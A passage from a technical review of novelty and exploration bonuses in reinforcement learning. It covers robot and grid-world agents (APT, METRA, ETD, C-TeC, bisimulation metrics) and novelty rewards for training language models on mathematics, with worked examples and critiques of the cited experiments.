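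Proto-RL had higher returns than APT on all eight Control Suite tasks tested, with ten runs each. The two methods differ in both the encoder and the sampling of candidates, so the result does not show which of these mattered.

### Bonuses that drift or rescale

A novelty bonus is meant to fall as the agent revisits a state, but an encoder that trains alongside the agent can also change the bonus for states the agent has not revisited. A familiar room may become more rewarding because the encoder has started to represent the pattern on its floor, or a barely explored room may become less rewarding because the encoder has stopped distinguishing between its states.

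APT's formula is particularly sensitive to the scale of the embeddings, because it raises each distance ρ to the 15th power. If every embedding grows by 10%, ρ¹⁵ grows by a factor of 4.2, and the bonus for a state far from its neighbours rises by about 1.4. A final layer that keeps each output between −1 and 1 limits such growth, and APT also divides the bonus by a running average.

Drift is a problem for the learning algorithm because the agent chooses actions by their estimated future reward, and it learned those estimates from earlier versions of the bonus. By the time it has learned to expect a high bonus in a region, the encoder may have changed, and the bonus with it. Liu and Abbeel list the changing reward among the limitations of APT and suggest that algorithms designed for it could do better. Yarats and colleagues describe a circular dependence, in which training a good encoder requires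 varied data that the agent needs a good encoder to collect.

Rescaling the bonus to a standard range keeps it comparable with the task reward, but it can hide a loss of diversity. An algorithm might normalise novelty scores within each batch by subtracting the batch average from each episode's score and dividing by the standard deviation. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that scores normalised within each batch can keep ranking episodes while their real diversity falls.

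| Stage of training | Raw novelty of three episodes | Normalised novelty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 10, 12, 14 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| late | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

The raw novelty has fallen by a factor of 100, but the learning algorithm receives the same numbers. It therefore keeps reinforcing the most novel episode of each batch, even when the episodes are nearly identical and differ only by noise. Belikov makes this point in a perspective article and reports no experiment on it. The arithmetic holds without one, but how often this happens in practice is unknown.

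Running averages can have the same effect more slowly. If a *Never Give Up* agent's behaviour becomes more repetitive, the average shrinks and ordinary differences again earn a bonus of about 3. A designer cannot distinguish this loss of variety from a change in the encoder's scale by looking at the bonus alone, but can detect it by also recording raw distances in a fixed space, such as simulator variables or the output of a frozen encoder.

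### The same world as a grid and as an image

In a later study, *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) changed the form of the agent's observations instead of the encoder alone. They used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys, in which the agent sees only the part of the grid near it. In half of the experiments the agent received this view as a compact code that lists the object in each cell, and in the other half as a colour image. Kayal and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 40 million steps in each of several environments, with five runs per condition.

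The study compared four intrinsic rewards. The first is the classic bonus of one over the square root of the number of visits. The second, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, rewards errors in predicting the next embedding and trains its encoder by inverse dynamics. The third, called Max Entropy in the study, rewards randomness in the agent's actions rather than an even spread over states. The fourth, DIAYN, rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to distinguishable states.

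With grid codes, agents using the visit count learned fastest in every environment and solved a 16-by-16 room with a locked door, where PPO alone, Max Entropy and DIAYN all struggled. With images, the visit count did poorly in most environments. Images hurt Max Entropy least, and in two environments it earned slightly more reward than the visit count. Max Entropy does not need to recognise a state, so a poor measure of novelty cannot affect it.

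Switching from codes to images changed the bonus's input, the policy's input and the counting rule at once. Learning a policy from images is harder regardless of the bonus. To count images, Kayal and colleagues used SimHash, which passes each image through a network with 512 outputs, multiplies the result by a random matrix and keeps only the plus and minus signs. Two images with the same string of signs count as one state.

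Kayal and colleagues blame both irrelevant detail in the pixels and the coarseness of the hash. The hash seems the more likely cause, because MiniGrid normally draws the same object the same way every time, so its images contain roughly the same information as the grid codes. If so, the agent's problem was that the coarse hash made different places look the same. This is the reverse of the problem in the disco maze, where the walls flickered and the random projection made every visit look new.

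*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that picks goals by how easily it can reach them and how rarely it has visited them. It estimates visits by counting the stored states within a fixed radius, after rescaling each variable to a common spread. This worked well with up to eight variables. But Yang and colleagues write that counts fail on images however one approximates them, because nearly every image is unique and so all the counts are about equal. They did not test this. Their claim fits raw images better than embeddings, since the inverse-dynamics encoder in the disco maze let an agent recognise places whose images never repeated.

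### How researchers score exploration

Scoring exploration also requires choosing a space. Two common scores are coverage, the share of possible states that the agent has visited at least once, and normalised entropy, the entropy of its visits divided by the highest possible value. In a grid of 100 cells, an agent that spreads its visits evenly scores 1 on both. An agent that spends 90% of its time in one cell and divides the rest evenly among the other 99 also has full coverage, but its normalised entropy is 0.17.

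Yang and colleagues found this difference in their grid worlds. SUN and all the methods they compared it with reached full coverage, but the entropies differed clearly, and SUN's was the highest. The next table gives their combined results for the grid worlds and all but one of the continuous environments, averaged over training, with 20 runs per environment. AdaGoal and DISCOVER are earlier methods that choose goals partly by how much several value estimates disagree.

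| Agent | Coverage | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| AdaGoal | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| DISCOVER | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| random actions | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but the gaps differ. Random actions achieve less than half of SUN's coverage but about four fifths of its entropy.

Both scores depend on which variables the researchers count. Yang and colleagues count a set of goal variables, usually two, and divide each continuous variable into 50 bins. A robot that waves its arms in one spot would score badly if the variables were its horizontal position, but well if they were its joint angles.

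| Source | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues | share of maze positions visited |
| Seo and colleagues | task return; entropy over the robot's body variables |
| Liu and Abbeel | game score; distinct states of the game's memory |
| Yarats and colleagues | task return; entropy over binned simulator states |
| Kayal and colleagues | task return; distinct observations; grid positions visited |
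| Yang and colleagues | coverage and entropy over goal variables |

A score based on the robot's position tends to favor encoders that keep position, and it may rate another encoder poorly even if that encoder gives the agent the variety its designer wanted. Using task return as the score avoids having to choose which variables to measure, but it rewards only the exploration that one task needs.

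Kayal and colleagues recorded several scores that disagreed widely. With grid codes, DIAYN reached the highest coverage of both observations and positions in most environments, but it generally had the lowest return. Maps of its visits show that it often concentrated on corners and other places that are easy to tell apart. In a large empty room, coverage of observations is a poor guide to coverage of positions, because many positions give the agent an identical view.

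Binning becomes impractical with more variables. In one version of a lunar lander task, Yang and colleagues include all eight state variables, and 50 bins for each would give about 39 trillion cells. They therefore score that version with the Kozachenko-Leonenko estimator. Its bias varies from policy to policy, so a small difference between two agents' scores could come from the estimator rather than their behaviour.

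## Agent experiments with distances based on time, dynamics or reward

The encoders compared so far place states by how their images look, or by what two images show about the action taken between them. A distance can instead depend on how many steps separate two states, which futures follow them, or how much reward the agent can expect from them.

### Why mutual information ignores distance

METRA, the best-known method based on temporal distance, belongs to a family called skill discovery. The agent draws a random vector z, called a skill, for each episode and keeps it throughout. The policy receives z along with the state, so different skills can produce different behaviour. Many skill discovery methods maximise the mutual information between skills and states. This is the relative entropy between p(s, z), which describes how often a state and a skill occur together, and p(s)p(z), which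 describes how often they would occur together if they were independent.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) point out in *METRA* that this mutual information ignores distance. Suppose there are two equally likely skills. If one moves a robot's foot a centimetre to the left and the other a centimetre to the right, a precise observer can always tell them apart, and the mutual information is log 2 = 0.69. If the skills take the robot to opposite ends of a stadium, it is still 0.69. The agent gains nothing by travelling farther because relative entropy doesn't depend on coordinates, the same property that made it useful in the proofs about stretching.

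*Exploration by Running Away from the Past* (Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in an agent without skills. The agent gets a reward for states that distinguish its recent behaviour from its past. In one version, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the density of recent visits to the density of a mixture of recent and past visits. If recent visits have weight β in the mixture, a state that never occurred in the past gets the maximum reward, log(1/β), however close it is to old states. The researchers warn that a simulated Ant can satisfy this objective just by moving its joints.

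Their other version uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. With temporal distance, a new pose that takes two steps to reach counts for little. However, this objective no longer maximises the lower bound on entropy growth that they started from.

### METRA's objective, step by step

METRA puts the Wasserstein distance in place of relative entropy inside mutual information. The result, the Wasserstein dependency measure, is hard to compute directly, but a standard theorem (Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality) turns it into a maximisation. It equals the largest possible value of

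average of f(s, z) over matched pairs − average of f(s, z) over shuffled pairs,

where f can be any 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that its value changes by no more than the distance between its inputs.

Park and colleagues then simplify. They write f(s, z) as a dot product φ(s)·ψ(z) of two embeddings and require each embedding to be 1-Lipschitz, which they note is not quite the same constraint. They look only at the last state of an episode, s_T, set ψ(z) = z, and draw skills that average to zero. The shuffled term vanishes, which leaves the average of φ(s_T)·z. The start state doesn't depend on the skill, so subtracting φ(s₀)·z changes nothing on average, and the remaining difference is a sum of one-step changes. Each step from s to s' therefore earns

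(φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

This is the agent's progress through the embedding in the direction of its skill.

The last choice is the distance in the Lipschitz constraint. With temporal distance, the constraint becomes

‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ 1

whenever s' is one step from s. Checking single steps is enough because a shortest path of n steps can then move the embedding by at most n.

For example, suppose a robot can swing a leg from one limit to the other in 10 steps, and can walk in one direction for 200 steps. A permitted encoder can place the two leg positions at most 10 apart, but it can place the ends of the walk up to 200 apart. If the embedding has only two coordinates, training favours using both for the robot's position on the floor. Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which data spread out most. Under some simplifying assumptions, Park and colleagues prove that a squared,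 linear version of METRA is equivalent to this method with temporal distance in place of straight-line distance.

The constraint limits how far the encoder can stretch a region but lets it compress one freely, so different leg poses at the same spot can share practically the same embedding. The agent then has no incentive to try them. The same applies to anything the agent can quickly change and change back, such as a light switch. METRA also keeps no record of past visits, so a long walk gets as much reward the hundredth time as the first. The agent's behavior varies because METRA samples different skills.

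Park and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified objective considers only straight-line motion in the embedding. The total reward for an episode is (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, so an agent that goes out to fetch something and returns to its starting state earns zero. The agent's physical path can still curve because the encoder is nonlinear. The researchers suggest that a more general ψ would relax the restriction.

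### METRA against 11 earlier methods

Park and colleagues trained agents without a task reward in five simulated environments. Ant and HalfCheetah agents received simulator variables, while a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen robot received camera images. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods, mostly over eight runs each. They scored locomotion by how much ground the agent covered and the kitchen robot by how many of six tasks it completed.

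The agents that pursued novelty or state entropy, including APT and RND, mostly moved chaotically. They failed to explore the ground fully even when controlling the Ant, where they didn't have to learn from images. Park and colleagues attribute this to the practically endless combinations of joint angles and positions, which can produce new states even while the robot stays in place. These agents benefited from a score that counted ground covered at any point in training, not only by the latest policy. METRA still had the best coverage in most environments and was the only method to discover varied ways of moving around from images of the quadruped and the humanoid. The exploration methods did reasonably well in the kitchen.

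The explanation about joint angles is plausible, but ground coverage doesn't measure new poses, so it can't confirm that explanation. An agent that stayed in place and kept finding new poses would be doing what its bonus rewards. METRA achieves a focus similar to that of Mutti and colleagues' variables, but without anyone picking variables by hand.

METRA also differs from APT in its learning algorithm and in having skills, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. LSD, an earlier skill-discovery method, is a better control. It uses the same kind of reward and constraint but measures straight-line distance between states, and Park and colleagues ran it in the same code as METRA. LSD discovered locomotion from simulator variables but failed to do so from images, where pixel distance means little.

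METRA's image-based experiments used coloured floors to help the agent work out its location. On a plain floor, two distant spots can produce identical images, and an encoder that receives only the current image can't tell them apart.

### Distance from the episode's earlier states

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance*, use temporal distance in a bonus with a memory, as *Never Give Up* does with its embeddings. Their method, ETD, uses the successor distance

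d(x, y) = log [p(y | y) / p(y | x)],

where p(y | x) is the discounted share of the future that an agent starting at x spends in y. This equals −log of the average of γᵀ, where γ is the discount factor and T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches y. If it always takes n steps, the distance is n log(1/γ), or about 0.01n for γ = 0.99. Unlike the least number of steps, the successor distance depends on the policy, so a place the agent could reach at once but rarely goes to is far away.

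A network learns this distance by matching states with later states from the same episode. The bonus for a new state is the smallest distance to it from any earlier state in the episode.

To check the learned distances, Jiang and colleagues collected 100 episodes of 50 steps in a spiral maze on a 17-by-17 grid. The distances increased along the spiral as they should, whereas distances between inverse-dynamics embeddings were uneven. The researchers then added the bonus to sparse task rewards in eight MiniGrid tasks, where ETD beat all the other methods. In the hardest task, the agent has to find a key hidden in a box and move a ball that blocks a door. ETD came close to the best possible score within 20 million steps and was twice as sample-efficient as the strongest competitor, NovelD, which relies on visit counts. When the researchers added random noise to every observation in a locked-door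 task, NovelD failed completely because no observation recurred, while ETD still performed well.

Such noise would affect exact temporal distance, since an agent could wait a very long time for one particular noisy observation to recur. The learned distance can be unaffected because noise drawn afresh at each step doesn't help the network match a state with its future. A picture that stayed on a screen for many steps would help with this matching, so the network might well represent it.

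ETD's reward is the smallest distance to the current state from any state in memory. The previous state is always in memory, so the reward is never larger than the distance of the latest step, and it is zero when the agent returns to an earlier state. ETD therefore doesn't directly reward the agent for being far from where it started.

### Rewarding an unpredictable future

Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, base the bonus on future states instead. Their method, C-TeC, trains one encoder for the current state and action and another for future states, so that the two embeddings are close when they come from the same trajectory. The bonus is the distance between the embedding of the current state and action and the embedding of a state sampled from later in the trajectory. It is large when the current state and action give little information about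 what follows.

If the encoders were perfect, the average bonus would be

−D[p(future | state, action), p(future)],

where D is relative entropy and p(future) describes futures across all stored trajectories. The agent thus prefers states that lead to a wide range of places it has already seen. Features that neither predict the future nor follow from the past drop out of the distance, and the agent doesn't explore them. In a grid of 256 by 256 cells with a region of random colours, C-TeC still covered every state.

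Mohamed and colleagues counted the distinct positions that C-TeC reached without a task reward. The counts come from dividing space into small cells.

| Environment | Position of | 30 million steps | 50 million steps | 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | torso | 1,119 | 1,916 | 2,500 |
| humanoid in a U-shaped maze | torso | 102 | 143 | 230 |
| robot arm with two bins | cube | 31,150 | 40,000 | 135,000 |

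In maze and robot-arm tasks, with five runs each, C-TeC covered more of the state space than APT, RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM). With C-TeC, the humanoid learned to escape its maze by jumping over the wall. The APT agents received simulator variables instead of images, and their encoder trained on copies of those variables with added random noise instead of on shifted and recoloured images. The result is therefore weak evidence of how APT would compare when given camera images.

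The comparison with ETD was closer. The two methods did about equally well in an Ant maze. C-TeC did better with the humanoid, though its results varied more, and ETD did better with the arm. C-TeC did much better in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Mohamed and colleagues tried several settings for C-TeC but used the published ones for ETD, which gives C-TeC some advantage.

They also built a small example in which the two methods disagree. The agent chooses between two branches with the same number of levels. It moves down a level at every step on the fast branch, but stays put 90% of the time on the slow one. The ETD agent chose the slow branch because the successor distance between levels is larger there. With γ = 0.99, the distance to the next level is 0.096 on the slow branch and 0.010 on the fast one, so the agent gets almost ten times as much reward for each new level on the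 slow branch, although it discovers no more. Mud or a jammed door could attract an ETD agent for the same reason.

### Bisimulation and the collapse without reward

A bisimulation metric makes two states close when they give similar rewards now and lead to states that are themselves close. Its definition is recursive:

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + c·W(next states of s, next states of t).

Here r is the expected reward under the current policy, c is a number below 1, and W is the Wasserstein distance, computed using d as the distance between states. To find d, an algorithm can start with all distances at zero and apply the rule repeatedly until they stop changing.

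This metric ignores flickering walls by definition. Two images of the same maze position with different random colours have the same reward and the same possible futures, so the distance between them is zero. But the distance between two rooms is also zero if neither ever leads to a reward, so the agent would have no reason to explore the second room after seeing the first. The metric considers only futures under the current policy, so it can treat a room with a door the agent never opens as identical to a room without one.

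If the agent has not yet found a reward, the first term is zero everywhere. Each application of the rule then multiplies distances by c, so they all shrink to zero. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a general bound that no distance can exceed the largest difference in reward divided by 1 − c. A bonus based on this metric therefore disappears when the agent most needs to explore.

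Sparse rewards cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor to a single reward of 1, after which nothing more happens, and c = 0.9. Two states that are n and m steps from the reward are 0.9ⁿ + 0.9ᵐ apart. This distance is 1.21 for states 1 and 11 steps from the reward but 0.007 for states 50 and 60 steps from it, although both pairs are ten steps apart.

In *BILE* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues proved a related result about the average distance between pairs of states. As a remedy, they add the errors of a network that predicts the next state to the reward term, so that states the network predicts poorly stay apart even without a reward. They then multiply the change in the embedding at each step by a random vector, as in METRA, and add the result to the task reward as a bonus.

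The remedy adds the errors together instead of subtracting them, so a poorly predicted state has a positive distance even from itself. The extra term fades as predictions improve, and without any reward the distances would shrink again. Random events that the network can never predict would keep adding to the distances.

Wang and colleagues report that BILE revealed more of the map than any competing method in Habitat, a simulator of real indoor spaces. It also did better than the others on four robot-arm tasks and four MiniGrid tasks. One competitor, LIBERTY, uses a bisimulation bonus without this remedy, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

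Liang and colleagues' method, TEB, replaces the actual reward in the metric with a random draw from a predicted bell curve whose width can't fall to zero. They prove that this keeps distances positive on average. If the bell curve is the same for every state and has standard deviation σ, the expected absolute difference between two draws is 1.13σ. The recursion then puts every pair of states the same distance apart, 1.13σ/(1 − c) when the reward term has weight 1. Such distances don't show which states differ, so any useful information has to come from differences between the predictions.

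TEB's bonus depends on Φ, each state's distance from an anchor, which is an average over a batch of recorded transitions. The bonus for a step from s to s' is γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The table gives the share of each maze that agents covered in 100,000 steps without a task reward, averaged over ten runs. CeSD is a skill-discovery method that trains several policies together.

| Maze | TEB | CeSD | ICM | RND | Proto-RL |
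|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-a | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Corridor2 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Square-tree | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Square-bottleneck | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

These scores are good but are weak evidence for bisimulation. In the mazes, Liang and colleagues computed the bonus directly on low-dimensional states and did not train an encoder with the metric. With no reward to predict, Φ is probably mostly the ordinary distance between the predicted next state and the batch average, so the agent gets a bonus for moving away from the middle of its recorded experience.

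The researchers also prove that the bonus never changes which policy is optimal. Without a task reward, every policy is equally good, and the theorem implies that this remains true with the bonus. The high coverage must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, such as the anchor moving during training.

Tasks with sparse rewards provide more relevant evidence. On six robot-arm tasks with camera images, TEB outperformed every competitor, with success rates of 87.9% at pulling an object with a stick and 98.4% at pushing one back. Liang and colleagues also trained agents with the metric but without the bonus, and predicted rewards worked better than actual ones on most of the three tasks tested. There are only three runs per task.

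### Comparing only states of similar value

An older method keeps the nearest-neighbour bonus but restricts which states it compares. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Value-Conditional State Entropy Exploration*, observed that seeking task reward conflicts with maximising state entropy. As an agent learns a task, it spends more time in high-value states, from which it expects a lot of reward. This lowers the entropy bonus in those states, so the agent returns to low-value states it has visited less.

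To fix this, they estimate entropy separately among states of similar value. They define the distance between two states as the larger of the distance between their embeddings and the difference between their estimated values. For example, suppose an agent is at position 5.0 with value 2, and its memory holds position 5.1 with value 0 and position 6.0 with value 2. By ordinary distance, the first memory is nearest, at 0.1. By the combined distance, the first is 2 away and the second is 1 away, so the agent's nearest neighbour is ten times farther away. The bonus is the logarithm of the combined distance to the nearest neighbour, plus a correction for how common the value is.

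In a MiniGrid task where the agent has to pass through a gap in a strip of lava, the average success rate over 16 runs was 88.8% with this bonus, compared with 13.9% with Seo and colleagues' random-encoder bonus. Kim and colleagues also stopped dividing the bonus by its standard deviation, so the value condition may not account for the whole gain.

The method still treats two states with the same embedding and value as one, so it misses differences that its encoder misses. It also needs useful value estimates. Kim and colleagues rescale the values in each batch to a standard spread, which can make small random differences between estimates as large as real ones before the agent finds any reward.

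### Steps that cannot be undone

METRA's distance cannot separate a reversible step from an irreversible one, because straight-line distance in its embedding is the same in both directions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this distance can be no larger than the shorter of the two temporal distances between a pair of states. They consider this harmless in their environments, where most movements are easy to reverse, but possibly too restrictive elsewhere.

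ETD's distance is asymmetric. The table applies both formulas to three moves, with γ = 0.99 and an agent that always takes the shortest route.

| Move | Steps there | Steps back | METRA: largest possible distance | ETD: distance there | ETD: distance back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a step on flat ground | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a drop from a ledge with a long climb back | 1 | 200 | 1 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
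| a drop with no way back | 1 | never | 1 | 0.01 | infinite |

The distance from the new state back to the earlier one distinguishes the three moves, but ETD's bonus uses only the distance from the earlier state to the new one. If the agent rarely steps off the ledge, that distance also grows, so an unusual fall can earn a larger bonus than a routine step.

The same network can estimate the distance back, so a designer could subtract that distance from the bonus. But the network learns from what the agent has done, and an agent that keeps moving outward provides few examples of returning. The network would therefore give similar estimates for places the agent cannot return from and places it could return from but never has.

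Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, tested what happens without asymmetry. Their method, C-Slerp, is a planner that works towards given goals, not a novelty bonus. It places embeddings on a sphere and scores a transition from s to t by rotating one embedding before comparing it with the other, which makes the score depend on direction. Without external reward, C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes, while RND and ICM had no successes in a billion steps. C-Slerp also had the highest success rate on most of 12 tasks involving mazes, walking robots and cubes.

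Learning failed when the researchers removed the rotation, which made the score symmetric, but the symmetry may not be the only reason. C-Slerp decides how many intermediate goals to set by applying the rotation repeatedly and checking which number of turns fits best. Without a rotation, every number fits equally well, so the planner also has no basis for choosing.

Even with the rotation, C-Slerp's score can't represent an impossible return. The score represents the logarithm of a probability ratio but always lies between −1 and 1, so for two equally common states, the return can appear at most e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely than the outward trip.

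C-TeC has no explicit return distance, but traps still affect its bonus. If the agent can never leave a state, its future is that state alone, and the ideal bonus is log p, where p is the state's share of all recorded futures. For a rare trap with p = 1%, the bonus is −4.6, which strongly deters the agent. For a trap that makes up 60% of recorded futures, it is only −0.5. A state whose future spreads evenly over half of 100 equally common states would get −0.7, so the agent would prefer the familiar trap. In the two-branch example, the C-TeC agent chose the branch that quickly took it to an end state, where it spent most of the episode.

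Distances based on reward separate the states before and after an irreversible step only if the step affects the reward. If the designer forgot to include a vase in the reward, the bisimulation distance between the states before and after it breaks is zero. If a fall lowers the agent's reward by 1 at every later step, then with c = 0.9 the states before and after the fall are 10 apart, the largest distance possible when rewards differ by at most 1. But the distance has no sign, so a bonus for covering distance rewards a permanent loss as much as a permanent gain of the same size.

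The value-conditional bonus has the same problem, because a new low-value state looks more novel when the agent compares it only with the few other states of similar value. The task reward can outweigh this bonus, as it may have done in the lava task. But Kim and colleagues' success rate measures only how often the agent reached the goal, not how often it entered the lava while learning.

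## Language-model experiments that reward novel answers

Developers of language models also use the novelty bonus in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. The method suits mathematics and code because a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run a test.

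### Why training narrows the range of answers

GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each an advantage:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. If every answer in the group is right, all the advantages are zero, so training does not encourage the model to keep a second correct method alongside the one it uses most. In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue that on easy problems the model then settles on a few patterns of reasoning.

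Researchers usually look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model scores practically 100% and the second still scores 50%. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* that training with GRPO raised a model's pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k.

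In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of reasoning become rarer during reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, tested it on 100 hard mathematics problems and used a classifier to label each passage of its reasoning. During training, the number of passages that tried out a tentative idea fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer, and the number that abandoned an approach fell from 0.41 to 0.08.

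### A whole answer as the state

Strictly, a language model's state is the problem plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token. Most of these novelty bonuses instead treat a finished answer as a single state and compare it with other finished answers.

The embedding can come from the model's own hidden layers, which compute a vector for every token. Tuyls and colleagues average the last layer's vectors over the whole answer and use a random projection to compress the average to 512 numbers. Averaging was more than twice as sample-efficient as using the vector of only one of the last two tokens. Hu and colleagues instead use MiniLM, a small separate text encoder.

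Hidden layers change as the model trains, so distances measured in them can drift, as they do in APT. Tuyls and colleagues measure novelty only within the current group to avoid comparing answers from different stages of training. Hu and colleagues can keep a memory of earlier answers because MiniLM stays fixed.

A designer can also define the state without an embedding. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a search agent that received a bonus of 0.1 when no other attempt in the batch had retrieved the same set of paragraph titles. An agent trained on task reward alone expanded its capabilities more. However, a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, and the model already produced 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem before training.

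### Nearest neighbours or unused directions

Let z be the embedding of a new answer and z₁, …, z_k its nearest neighbours among past answers. The k-NN cosine bonus is their average cosine distance from z:

(1/k) Σⱼ [1 − cos(z, zⱼ)].

For vectors of length 1, this is half the average squared Euclidean distance. The bonus has no logarithm, so it is not an entropy estimate, even up to constants. It also relies on comparisons between passages, where Nielsen and colleagues found misleading hubs.

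The elliptical bonus comes from the theory of linear regression:

zᵀA⁻¹z, where A = λI + Σⱼ zⱼzⱼᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a positive constant, and the sum runs over all past answers. The matrix A records how much those answers have used each direction of the embedding space, and the bonus is large in directions they have hardly used.

For example, take 100 past answers at (1, 0, 0) and 100 at (0, 1, 0), with λ = 1 and k = 16.

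| New answer | k-NN cosine bonus | Elliptical bonus |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), an exact repeat | 0 | 0.01 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), halfway between the clusters | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| (−1, 0, 0), opposite the first cluster | 1 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0, 1), an unused direction | 1 | 1 |

If the first direction stood for algebra and the second for geometry, an answer that combined them would count as fairly new under the k-NN bonus but as a repeat under the elliptical one.

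The elliptical bonus is also less sensitive to stretching. If past answers have covered every direction well enough for λ to be negligible, multiplying every embedding by the same invertible matrix barely changes the bonus, because the changes to z and A cancel. An encoder that exaggerates one direction everywhere therefore does little harm. An encoder that stretches some regions more than others can still distort the bonus, and a direction that represents only formatting can count as much as one that represents the mathematics.

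### An explorer and a student

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, give a novelty bonus to one copy of a model but not to another. The first copy, the explorer, trains with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. A correct answer earns 1 plus a weight (usually 0.5) times its novelty, and a wrong answer earns −1. Very long answers lose up to 1 point.

The researchers then collect the explorer's answers and discard any that are wrong, too long or stuck in a loop. They keep the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in all. A second copy of the original model, the student, learns to imitate these answers and then trains with DAPO using a reward for correctness alone. The explorer trains for 200 steps and the student for 100, for a total equal to the baseline's 300.

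They compared three bonuses on Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scores are average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Bonus | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.42 |
| DAPO | none | 45.63 |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | RND | 45.08 |
| explorer and student | k-NN | 47.37 |
| explorer and student | elliptical | 48.06 |
| explorer and student | RND | 48.93 |

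With several rounds of exploration and imitation, the RND version reached 51.81, and its pass@64 was 83.04, compared with 74.64 for DAPO.

The ranking of the three bonuses does not show that RND estimates novelty best. The RND bonus uses layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model, while the other two use only the last layer, so changing the bonus changed both the encoder and the estimator. In preliminary tests, Punjwani and Goldblum found that several intermediate layers gave a cleaner signal than the last one, so the encoder might explain the whole difference. The three bonuses also have different scales, so the same weight of 0.5 may influence the explorer more with one bonus than with another.

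The k-NN version may also treat an answer as new because of its topic. It compares each right answer with the 4,096 most recent right answers to any problem. The researchers drew problems without replacement, so apart from other answers in the same group, the neighbours are answers to different problems. DAPO subtracts the group average, which removes any bonus shared by all the right answers to one problem, but the remaining differences don't necessarily reflect differences in method.

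About 70% of the k-NN version's gain over DAPO came from one 30-problem exam, AIME 2026. The DAPO baseline also had no explorer, so the gains in the table combine the effect of the bonus with that of filtering and imitation. A baseline with an explorer trained on correctness alone would separate the two.

Punjwani and Goldblum also report that one round beats DAPO trained for four times as many steps, which scored 47.28. That comparison is hard to trust because, for all three models they tested and every value of k, the score for longer training is within 0.01 of the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and the one-round student. Independent training runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern.

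The argument for keeping the bonus away from the final model is that adding it directly made results worse. The average mathematics score fell slightly below DAPO's for all three models. The model also did worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following than it had before any training, although its mathematics had improved. The mathematics reward covers only a small part of what a model can do, so it can't detect or repair damage elsewhere. The drops were modest. The researchers suggest they would grow in larger training runs, but this is speculation.

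### Exploring with hidden states

Tuyls and colleagues first tested the elliptical bonus without training the model, so any gain couldn't be a side effect of training. They sampled a large pool of answers to each problem, repeatedly picked the one with the highest bonus relative to those already picked, and counted how many picks it took to find a right answer. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this method improved efficiency by more than 50% over random picks on four sets of mathematics and coding problems.

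The benefit depended on the model that supplied the embeddings. Stronger models nearly always improved, while the weakest, with half a billion parameters, did no better or did worse. The method also failed at higher sampling temperatures, which make a model choose less likely words more often. The researchers suspect that the resulting incoherent answers looked novel in the embedding but were no more likely to be right.

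They then added the elliptical bonus to GRPO for a model with 7 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus needed 80 attempts per problem to match plain GRPO's result with 256. A rival method that rewards improbable correct answers did slightly better up to 64 attempts, but the elliptical bonus did better beyond that. Answers from the model trained with the bonus were also less likely under the original model than GRPO's, which could reflect unusual wording or unusual methods.

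### Sentence embeddings in ExTra

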